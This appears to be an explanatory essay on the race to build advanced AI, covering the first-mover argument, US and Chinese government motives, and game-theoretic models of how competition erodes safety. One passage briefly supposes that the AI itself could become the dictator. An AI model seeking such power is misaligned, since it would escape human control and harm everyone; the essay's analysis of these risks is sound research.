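People who make the first-mover argument tend to be sure that they are safer than their rivals. Musk helped found OpenAI because he distrusted Google, and founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build what they saw as a more safety-minded company. At most one of these companies can be the safest, so if each believes that it is, most of them are wrong. Their mistakes probably lean toward overconfidence, because a group that overrates its own caution is more likely to start an AI company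 than one that judges itself accurately.

There is fairly good evidence that joining the race speeds it up. OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Google from getting there first, but their success made Google try harder. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. ChatGPT had a larger effect. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who favours an American race, wrote in Situational Awareness that Google hadn't focused on an intense AI effort until ChatGPT appeared, and that a year and a half later it was competing very seriously.

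Anthropic may have done something similar. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that it would release only second-best models. According to the post, Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that the company itself described as frontier systems.

Defenders can reply that the hurry would have come anyway, because Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and some other company would surely have turned it into a popular chatbot before long. Nobody can know how much sooner the hurry came because of OpenAI. But if AI companies are this easy to replace, it is harder to believe that one more company at the frontier makes a great difference to safety.

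A better reply is that a careful company can reduce the risk from its rivals' systems without winning. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the protections the company would need before building more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind have since served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. If those laws make every developer safer, Anthropic's entry may have been worthwhile even if it sped up the race somewhat. This is the strongest evidence for Anthropic's bet, though it supports being influential more than being first.

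The same policy is also the best test of whether a careful company stays careful. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive argued that Anthropic shouldn't bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

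The decision is consistent with Anthropic's argument, since a company that pauses alone leaves the frontier to developers it considers less careful. But by that reasoning the company should keep going in any close race, even if its own systems become more dangerous. Brockman wanted OpenAI to avoid this. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote in January 2018, adding that OpenAI shouldn't be willing to destroy the world in a close race. That April OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious, value-aligned project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI has never announced that it has found such a project. Its promise matches the table's prediction for someone who wants to shape the technology and trusts the rival.

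The leading companies' chief executives have since backed the idea of slowing down together. People who want a safe outcome would back it, but so might people who want power and doubt that their rivals will ever agree.

All of these motives also assume that the winner can control what it builds. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on AI and dictatorship, considers three possible dictators: the owner of an AI company, a government, and the AI itself. In the last case, the winner would gain neither power nor influence, and would only have stopped its rival from being defeated in the same way.

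### What the American government wants

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", opens by saying that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), the plan says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's rules for AI and gain both economically and militarily. This is a kind of first-mover argument, but the advantage goes to the country with the most AI companies, users and infrastructure, which may not be the first to build superintelligence.

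China hardly appears in the plan. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, count two mentions and complain that neither shows concern about Beijing's political goals. On its own, the plan reads more like a wish for dominance and influence over standards than a response to a threat.

Some American politicians in both parties warn against falling behind China on AI. Vice President JD Vance has said that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI that China controls. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, has told the military to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, where AI systems don't fully do what people intend. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has said that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

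President Trump's announcements in autumn 2026 could come from a desire to be first or from fear of a rival. He created the Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States ahead, and said he didn't want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI. If the government only wanted to keep superintelligence from China, a reliable agreement that neither country would build it should be about as good as winning. His refusal to seek one suggests that he either wants the lead for its own sake or thinks no agreement with China could be reliable.

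Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement to slow down and then cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to it. China is also behind in advanced models and the chips to run them, so it would gain from a slowdown that gave it time to catch up. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should cut off China's access to the technology and go as fast as possible itself.

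### Aschenbrenner's case for democracies

Aschenbrenner applies the "better us" argument to countries. He believes in democracy, but his case doesn't depend on Americans having better values. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants the most powerful technology in history to belong to societies that can notice and correct their mistakes.

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse an order or join a revolt. Robotic forces could be perfectly obedient, and AI systems could watch every citizen for signs of dissent, so a dictator with superintelligence might never fall. If a democracy used superintelligence badly, voters could still change course, but a victory for the Chinese Communist Party might be permanent. Aschenbrenner points to the Party's detention of a million Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong as reasons not to rely on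 its restraint.

This is a strong argument against letting a dictator have superintelligence first. It is a weaker argument for giving it to any particular democratic government, because an obedient robot army would also free an elected president from relying on soldiers who can refuse orders. Katzke and Futerman's worry about the small group in charge of an American project applies here. Aschenbrenner hopes the American constitutional tradition would hold, but it is unclear whether it would without that check.

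His plan also needs a government that would spend its lead on safety, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The current administration shows little sign of doing so. One of Trump's first acts in office was to rescind President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information, and Hegseth's instructions favor speed over delay. A later government might act differently, so the argument for racing now depends partly on who is in office when the lead matters.

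### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

When Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024, he was mostly predicting a Chinese race. He wrote about what would happen once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and admitted that he didn't know its intentions. He still argued that the United States should prepare for an all-out Chinese effort, because the consequences of being wrong would be so serious.

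China's published plans are mostly about using AI. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The article that alarmed Musk that July said China intended to use AI for farming, manufacturing, domestic security and surveillance. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for the penetration of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It sets no date for building AGI or superintelligence.

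Some evidence supports the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence is much less ambiguous. A company's ambitions aren't the government's, but Beijing could adopt them quickly if it decided they mattered.

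In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for governing AI internationally and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg, in a section that they say Claude largely wrote, interpret the proposal as a way for a country in second place to delay the leader and get its technology. That may be right, but a government that sincerely feared an AI race would probably have proposed much the same thing, so the proposal is weak evidence for either motive.

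The public evidence fits a race to adopt AI better than a crash programme to build superintelligence. It can't rule out a secret programme, since the Chinese government would be unlikely to publish a plan for one.

A race for adoption could still change the balance of power. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior American national security figures, who often described adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared a military with AI it can't absorb to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. If he is right, China could gain more military power from slightly worse models that its forces use than the United States gains from better ones that its forces don't. Americans would then have good reason to compete with China, but mainly by getting AI into use. They would have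 much less reason to rush the next model through its safety tests.

### Whether the United States is creating its own rival

The law professors Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race may be helping to create one. Each country invests in AI to protect itself, the other sees a threat and invests more, and both end up less secure. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson also object that the competition has no finish line. To win permanently, the United States would have to stop China from ever catching up, which would mean conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into lasting submission. They think anyone who has this in mind should tell the public.

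Some people also benefit from talk of a race. Arbel and Tokson quote technology lobbyists who cited competition with China as a reason for a ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states. A lobbyist with something to gain may still be right about China, but that interest is a reason to check the claim against other evidence.

The professors agree that an American lead is worth having and that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages. But they think deploying such a system before anyone knows how to make it reliably safe would be extraordinarily reckless, and they would rather the United States led by making more useful and dependable AI.

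Dodge and Hochberg think the conflict between the United States and China drives their competition over AI, not the reverse. In their view, the two countries want different world orders, and China is preparing to invade Taiwan however Americans describe the contest. On this account, American restraint would weaken the United States without ending the conflict.

The rivalry between the United States and China is older than the talk of an AI race and wouldn't end with it. But a government can want Taiwan and AI for its army without trying to build superintelligence. Whether China tries may depend a good deal on what it thinks the United States is doing. A Chinese official can read that Washington wants global dominance in AI, has created a Super Intelligence Force and doesn't want to govern the technology jointly. That official has much the same reason to fear coming second as Jay Clayton,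 the head of the force, gives for wanting to be first.

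## How a prize for finishing first makes rivals hurry

The first-mover argument assumes that competitors try harder when the winner gets much more than the runner-up. Economists have modeled such races since the 1970s, mostly as companies competing for patents. Deriving the basic result takes only simple arithmetic.

### A simple contest

In a Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock, two companies compete for a prize. Each decides how much to spend and never gets the money back. Its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so if one spends 30 and the other 10, the first has a 75 percent chance.

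Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing. If both spend 10, each has a half chance of winning and can expect to make 50 minus 10, or 40. But either could do better by spending 20. That would be two-thirds of the total spending and give it a two-thirds chance of winning, worth about 67, which leaves about 47 after its spending. The other company then has reason to spend more too. Once both spend 25, neither gains by spending more, because another unit of spending would add slightly less than one unit of expected winnings. Each can then expect to make 25, down from 40 when both spent 10.

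If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, the total is still 100, but only 20 of it depends on winning. Each company then spends 5 and can expect to make 45. In general, a company that spends x against a rival's y can expect to make the loser's prize plus G × x/(x + y) − x, where G is the gap between the two prizes. Its best choice of x satisfies Gy/(x + y)² = 1. When both spend the same amount, x = G/4, a quarter of the gap, however large the loser's prize is.

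| Winner gets | Loser gets | Each spends | Each expects to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 60 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 980 | 5 | 985 |

The third contest is worth about 20 times as much as the first, but the companies spend a fifth as much on winning it. As in Abraham and colleagues' model, spending depends on the gap between the prizes rather than their total.

A company that holds back alone in this contest slows its rival a little but lowers its own expected profit. If one company in the first row cuts its spending from 25 to 4, the other does best by cutting to 16. The company that cut to 4 then has only a 20 percent chance of winning, and its expected profit falls from 25 to 16.

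As more companies compete, each spends less but their total spending rises. Three companies competing for a prize worth 100 spend about 22 each, or about 67 in total. Ten spend 9 each, or 90 in total, which is nearly as much as the prize is worth.

### Patent races

Spending in the simple contest only improves the spender's chance of winning, whereas research can produce something useful. A second company in a patent race makes a discovery more likely, but it also takes some of the first company's expected winnings.

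Suppose a discovery is worth 100 to whoever patents it, and a research project costs 30 and has a 60 percent chance of success. A company working alone expects a profit of 30. A second company's project would raise the overall chance of a discovery from 60 to 84 percent, which adds 24 of value at a cost of 30, so society would be better off without the second project. But the second company still enters because it expects to win 42, assuming each company is equally likely to get the patent if both succeed. Of that 42, 18 comes at the first company's expense.

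Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, found both problems in a model of patent races, where companies duplicate one another's research and too many of them enter. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, showed that competition can also make research faster than is good for society, while companies take too few risks in choosing what to research. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* points out that some duplication is still worthwhile because it makes success more likely. If the discovery in the example were also worth 50 to customers, the second project would add 36 of value at a cost of 30, and society would want both companies in the race. Defenders of the AI race can make the same argument about cures or cheap energy that would arrive sooner.

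In these early models, a company's chance of making the discovery depends only on what it is doing now, so nobody can pull ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, let companies build up experience. They began with a race that would be profitable for one company but not for two. If the follower can never overtake the leader in experience, even the smallest head start ends the competition. The leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable whatever its rival does. The follower foresees this and drops out at the start, even though a lucky discovery could still have won it the patent.

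The race becomes fierce if the follower can catch up before the leader notices. In another of their models, each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay. Each company can take one step towards the discovery per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5, and two steps in a period cost 12. A company with no rival and six steps to go would take them one at a time and spend 30. Two companies that are level, each with six steps to go, will both take two steps per period. They finish in three periods instead of six and spend 36 each, for a total of 72, compared with 30 for the company with no rival.

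Companies that are level sprint because one that falls even a step behind can expect no profit. A company one step behind sometimes gives up and sometimes sprints to catch up, but at two steps behind it drops out, and the leader goes back to the cheaper pace. A larger prize makes level companies sprint for more of the race, from the last eight steps when the patent is worth 100 to the last 16 when it is worth 200. But a larger prize doesn't bring back a follower that is two steps behind.

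Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would if it had no rival. They added luck to the race in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) and found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows.

These models give some support to Aschenbrenner's hope that a country with a wide lead could slow down without losing its lead. But the country first has to get through the close part of the race, and its rival has to accept that it has lost. AI companies don't look much like the followers who give up. Fudenberg and his colleagues expect followers to keep fighting when they can overtake the leader and when rivals know little about one another's progress. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI, and AI companies see little of one another's unfinished work.

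### How people behave in experiments

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the 1987 model in a laboratory and found only limited support for it. Competitors who were level invested more as they neared the end, as the model predicts. But people generally invested more the further they had got, which the theory doesn't explain. Leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind. Most importantly for the AI race, a widening gap didn't turn the contest into a near-monopoly.

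A more recent experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, produced results closer to the theory. It paired people anonymously and gave some of them a head start. Average effort was highest when the two rivals were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. People also invested more after some of their rival's knowledge had spilled over to them in the previous round.

Data from real industries are consistent with this. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found that innovation rises and then falls as competition to sell products gets tougher. They explain this with a model in which competition spurs neck-and-neck companies to innovate but discourages those that have fallen behind.

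There is therefore fairly good evidence that close rivals try hard, but weaker evidence that followers give up. All of it comes from laboratory games and ordinary industries, and we can't learn much from how students play for a few dollars about how a government would act if it thought its survival was at stake.

### Three companies and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race that differs from a patent race because the invention might destroy the winner as well as the losers. Three AI companies are going through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

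The danger rises as the models improve and falls as people learn more about safety. Going slower gives people time to learn more about safety before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes them to dangerous systems for more months. A catastrophe at any one of the three companies wipes out all of them.

A company's expected payoff is the product of three terms: the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, a discount for waiting, and B + pΠ. Here B is what every surviving company keeps, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and p is the company's chance of winning that prize. The prize makes up half of the industry's value. Arriving a year before two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 55 percent.

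Gan then asks how much safer another month of delay would have to make the takeoff for the companies to accept it. If a common rule set the same pace for all three to maximize their joint payoff, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in the cumulative hazard would be enough. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the danger in each month, and is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. A racing company would need a reduction of about 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 offsets the ordinary loss from waiting, another 0.5 arises because the company ignores the risk its research imposes on the other two, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

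The table shows where each arrangement ends up. The 37 months in the second row follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the risk it creates | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
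| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule almost stops capability research at first, and progress continues mainly because the supply of computing power keeps doubling every six months. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year would do much less, and the takeoff would last 30 months, with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or 91 percent. If the companies first start counting all the risk they create, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters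 because each cause makes the other worse. A company that counts only a third of the risk it creates behaves as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large.

Shrinking the prize has a large effect, as in the simple contest. If the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the companies devote about 8 percent of their computing power to capability, and the probability of catastrophe drops to 49 percent. Adding competitors has a different effect than in the simple contest. Two companies devote 11 percent each, while four devote 95 percent each, the most the model allows. With more companies, each one takes into account a smaller share of the risk and has more rivals to take the prize from. This assumes that the industry's total risk at a given pace doesn't depend on how many companies there are. If each new company adds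 its own risk, each may slow down as others join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

One company's restraint achieves little here too. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability spending only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. An agreement that doesn't limit speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, wouldn't change the companies' reasons to hurry. Publishing every discovery immediately would change them, because each company's research would move all of them forward together and nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

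### The main weakness of Gan's result

The 18 months are an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75 percent probability of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would devote half of their computing power to capability, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share.

The calculation therefore attributes to the contest whatever the model's other causes can't explain. If companies hurry because they are overconfident about safety, or because their leaders want to beat China, it will attribute that to the prize as well. Measuring the contest's effect would take evidence of how much a month's head start improves an AI company's chance of leading the market, and Gan doesn't have any.

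The result also depends on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is. If the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule when it is removed first, and 44 percent on average over both orders. The companies' neglect of the risk to others then explains more of the gap than the contest does. Below about 12 percent, impatience and neglected risk are enough to push the companies in the model past the assumed pace without a contest.

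Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent. Those figures aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than average, so they don't refute the result. But someone who thinks the danger is small should expect these companies to hurry even without a special prize for finishing first.

### When waiting loses its value

Uncertainty is usually a good reason to wait. Suppose a product costs 100 to launch and is equally likely to be worth 160 or 60. Launching now makes an average profit of 10. Waiting a year to learn the product's value, and launching only if it is 160, makes an average profit of 30. Economists call the right to wait a real option, because it resembles a financial option to buy something later. But if a rival will take the market during that year, the option is worth nothing, and the company should launch now.

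Rivals may hurry or wait, depending on which incentive is stronger. In Helen Weeds's 2002 model, rivals facing enough uncertainty may both hold off, like marathon runners who stay together until the final sprint. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this restraint disappears in a race for AGI, because waiting doesn't protect a country from a disaster that its rival causes.

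In Tan's model, two countries can deploy AGI at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, and is then worth V, of which the country that deploys second gets a share S. If it isn't safe, both countries suffer a loss of D. The payoffs are:

- First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with going second. The comparison then depends only on whether the expected prize gap, (1 − 2S)πV, is larger than the cost of deploying.

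In one example, an AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 25 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other. The first country bears a deployment cost of 10, and each country loses 100 in a disaster. The country that goes first can expect to lose 10 and the other 20, so each would rather go first. If the disaster loss doubles to 200, the expected losses rise to 30 and 40, and going first is still better by 10. Tan calls the conditions under which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

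A country that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it gives its own AGI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, going first reduces its expected disaster losses by 10. In this example, that covers the cost of deployment, so the country would be willing to deploy even a worthless AGI to stop its rival from deploying first. The "better us" argument therefore gets stronger the more its supporters fear the technology.

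Tan concludes that racing is the only rational choice, but this holds only if the other country will deploy anyway. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than losing 10, so the example is a coordination game like the one Abraham and colleagues describe. Tan replies that the race has already begun and that each side must assume the other will continue. That may be true, but it is a claim about what the countries believe, and the cancelled term doesn't prove it.

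*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gets a very different result from a race between two companies that can stop at any time and keep earning money from what they have already built. A company keeps going while the extra profit from a further advance outweighs the added danger. If another month would raise its profits by 3 percent and bring a 2 percent risk of losing everything, it continues. If the risk is 4 percent, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. When each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, both do stop, though competition may carry them further than a monopolist would go. The risk of a shared catastrophe can therefore restrain a race after it has begun, at least when stopping doesn't mean losing everything.

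Uncertainty also matters less in Tan's model than its real-options framework suggests. Tan acknowledges that the point at which a country deploys doesn't depend on how unpredictable the value of AGI is, so the model doesn't measure what a country would gain by waiting to learn more.

The most important assumption is that second place is worth nothing or almost nothing. In the example, a country would prefer to go second if the follower got more than a quarter of the value. Tan sets the follower's share near zero, arguing that AGI would let its first owner dominate everyone else economically and militarily. The model simply assumes this claim, which is the second step of the first-mover argument.

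## How hurrying lowers safety

Hurrying lowers safety when precautions slow development, for example because testers need another month, or because engineers who study a model's failures could be making it more capable instead. A company that hurries by hiring more researchers or buying more computing power may still test its next model just as thoroughly. Several models of AI races include a trade-off between speed and safety. In all of them, a bigger prize gap makes competitors less careful, but their results differ on whether secrecy makes a race safer and whether extra competitors make it more dangerous.

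### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

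A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The letter e stands for enmity, which is how much less a team gets when a rival wins than when it wins itself, so it is also the gap between the winner's prize and everyone else's. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of µ shows how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. A team can add at most 1 point to its score by dropping all its precautions. At µ = 2, an average team that did so would merely tie with the most capable team, if that team took every precaution.

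Suppose no team knows any capabilities, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the higher chance of winning gains it εes/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which is an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

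With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the formula gives s = 1, so no team cuts corners and the risk of disaster is zero. With five teams, it gives s = 0.4, and the risk rises to 60 percent. Each team then has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it is less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams have the most reason to neglect safety, because they will probably lose otherwise. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. For two fully hostile teams, that is x/2. The more capable team always wins, and with µ = 2 its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33 percent.

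If every team's capability is public, the result depends on the leader's lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore deter overtaking by choosing s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. A leader 0.3 points ahead of a fully hostile rival (e = 1) takes only 30 percent of the possible precautions. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42 percent.

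The formulas give these risks of disaster at µ = 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Teams are more tempted to cut corners on safety when ability matters less to winning the race. If µ, which measures how much ability matters, is 1, two fully hostile teams face a 50 percent risk of disaster when neither knows any team's capabilities, and a 67 percent risk when each knows only its own or both teams'. If µ is 4, the risk is 0 percent when neither knows any team's capabilities, 8 percent when each knows only its own, and 23 percent when each knows both.

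More teams usually mean more danger, except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. When µ, the importance of ability, is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

The comparisons between rows, especially the effect of enmity, are more useful than the percentages themselves, which are not forecasts for AI. The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and that a team gains speed in exact proportion to the safety it gives up. Nobody has measured either for a real AI company. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, notes that companies may have little enmity if the first-mover advantage is weak, or if a disaster would damage an economy they all depend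 on. How much a race lowers safety therefore depends on the disputed second step of the first-mover argument, that the first builder keeps most of the value.

### When small leads decide the race

The 2013 model suggests that openness about progress could make AI development less safe, because two rivals who discover that they are equally advanced will both take fewer precautions. People who want AI companies to cooperate usually want this kind of openness.

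Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the 2013 model, a team ahead by a thousandth of a point is certain to win. The 2023 model adds luck, so a team d points ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures decisiveness. A team 0.1 points ahead wins 62 percent of the time at m = 5 and 88 percent of the time at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

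Rivals who can see one another's capabilities take more care when they are far apart and drastic risks when they are close. If small leads decide the race, close rivals create so much danger that the race is less safe when capabilities are public than when they are private. If luck matters more, close rivals gain less by cutting corners, and the race is safer when capabilities are public. Rivals who know only their own capability can never be sure that they are far apart, so they have less reason to take care.

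*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 working draft by Emery, Park and Trager, gives an example in which capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. In this example, public information is more dangerous only when m, which sets how strongly a lead in capability affects the chance of winning, is above about 6. At that level, a team 0.1 points ahead wins about 65 percent of the time, and a team 0.5 points ahead about 95 percent. The draft calls the assumption behind the 2013 result extreme, but the result can hold even when the smallest lead doesn't guarantee a win.

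According to the draft, small leads will probably matter more if progress comes from adding computing power to known methods, and less if researchers don't know which methods will work. AI companies have often overtaken one another, which suggests that small leads haven't had much lasting effect so far. But the first-mover argument is about the end of the race, when a short lead might supposedly become permanent. People who expect a permanent lead have more reason to worry about two companies learning that they are level than people who expect gradual progress do.

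*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* also attributes the race to the bottom to the assumption that the slightest edge wins. Under that assumption, giving up a little safety does a competitor almost no harm and wins it the whole prize, so each keeps undercutting the other. If a slightly better system is only slightly more likely to win, the undercutting stops well before safety reaches zero.

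The 2013 model also understates the risk by counting only the winner's precautions. A losing company may also have a dangerous system by the time the race ends. Emery and colleagues let overall safety depend partly on the losers, and found that the risk rises as the losers matter more. When only the winner's precautions count, two fully hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities face no risk at µ = 2. If half of overall safety depends on the loser, each team takes only half the possible precautions, and the risk rises to 50 percent. A fully hostile team gets nothing if it loses, whether the winner's AI succeeds or fails, so it doesn't mind if its own carelessness ruins a rival's success.

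### Hostile followers and safer technology

In the 2013 model, the closest races are the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a race with a gap between the competitors can be more dangerous. It models two states competing over many rounds. In each round, a state may learn more about the technology and then decides whether to deploy it or wait. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

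A follower that is far behind waits, because it has little chance even with the riskiest version. A moderately hostile follower also waits, because losing isn't terrible enough to justify the gamble. But a very hostile follower within reach of the leader will cut corners on safety, and the leader may take more risks in response. The danger falls if the follower catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race in which a runner slightly behind can win only by cheating, while runners who are level have little reason to cheat and those far behind have given up.

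This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to build a wide lead and use part of it for safety work. A lead would make the race safer if it were so wide that China stopped trying, but it could be more dangerous than a tie if a hostile Chinese government could still catch up. Export controls on chips might produce either result, depending on how much they slow China and how much they increase its hostility.

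Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the danger, an effect economists call risk compensation. Suppose a powerful system has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster and a weaker one has a 5 percent chance. Both states think 30 percent is too high, so they would deploy only the weaker system. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful system to 15 percent, which the states are willing to accept for a better chance of winning. The states now face three times the risk they would have faced without the research.

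If the researchers kept going and reduced the risk to 3 percent, everyone would be safer than at the start. Once the states accept the powerful system, any further improvement reduces the total risk. Hostile states reach that point sooner because they accept the system while it is still quite dangerous. So safety research is most likely to backfire when rivals are fairly friendly and the improvement is modest. This result comes from a model of two states and is not an estimate of how often AI safety research has backfired.

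### More companies and the race to the bottom

Companies have limited money, staff and computing power, so the more they put into speed, the less they have left for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources. In the model, dividing the pool among more companies shifts resources from safety towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

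Competition can lower safety by leading companies to spend more of their budgets on speed. In a Tullock contest, each company's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. Suppose the winner's chance of causing a disaster is the share of its own budget that it spent on speed, and losers get nothing. If n companies have equal budgets, each does best by spending (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its budget on speed, which is 33 percent with two companies, 40 percent with three and 47 percent with ten. Even if the total budget stays the same, less of it goes to safety as more companies compete.

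In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies in a small industry expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. As in Tan's model, staying out wouldn't protect a company from a catastrophe, so, as Dziuda puts it in UChicago Harris (2026), it "may as well participate". The new result is that the number of competitors can determine whether companies race despite the negative expected value.

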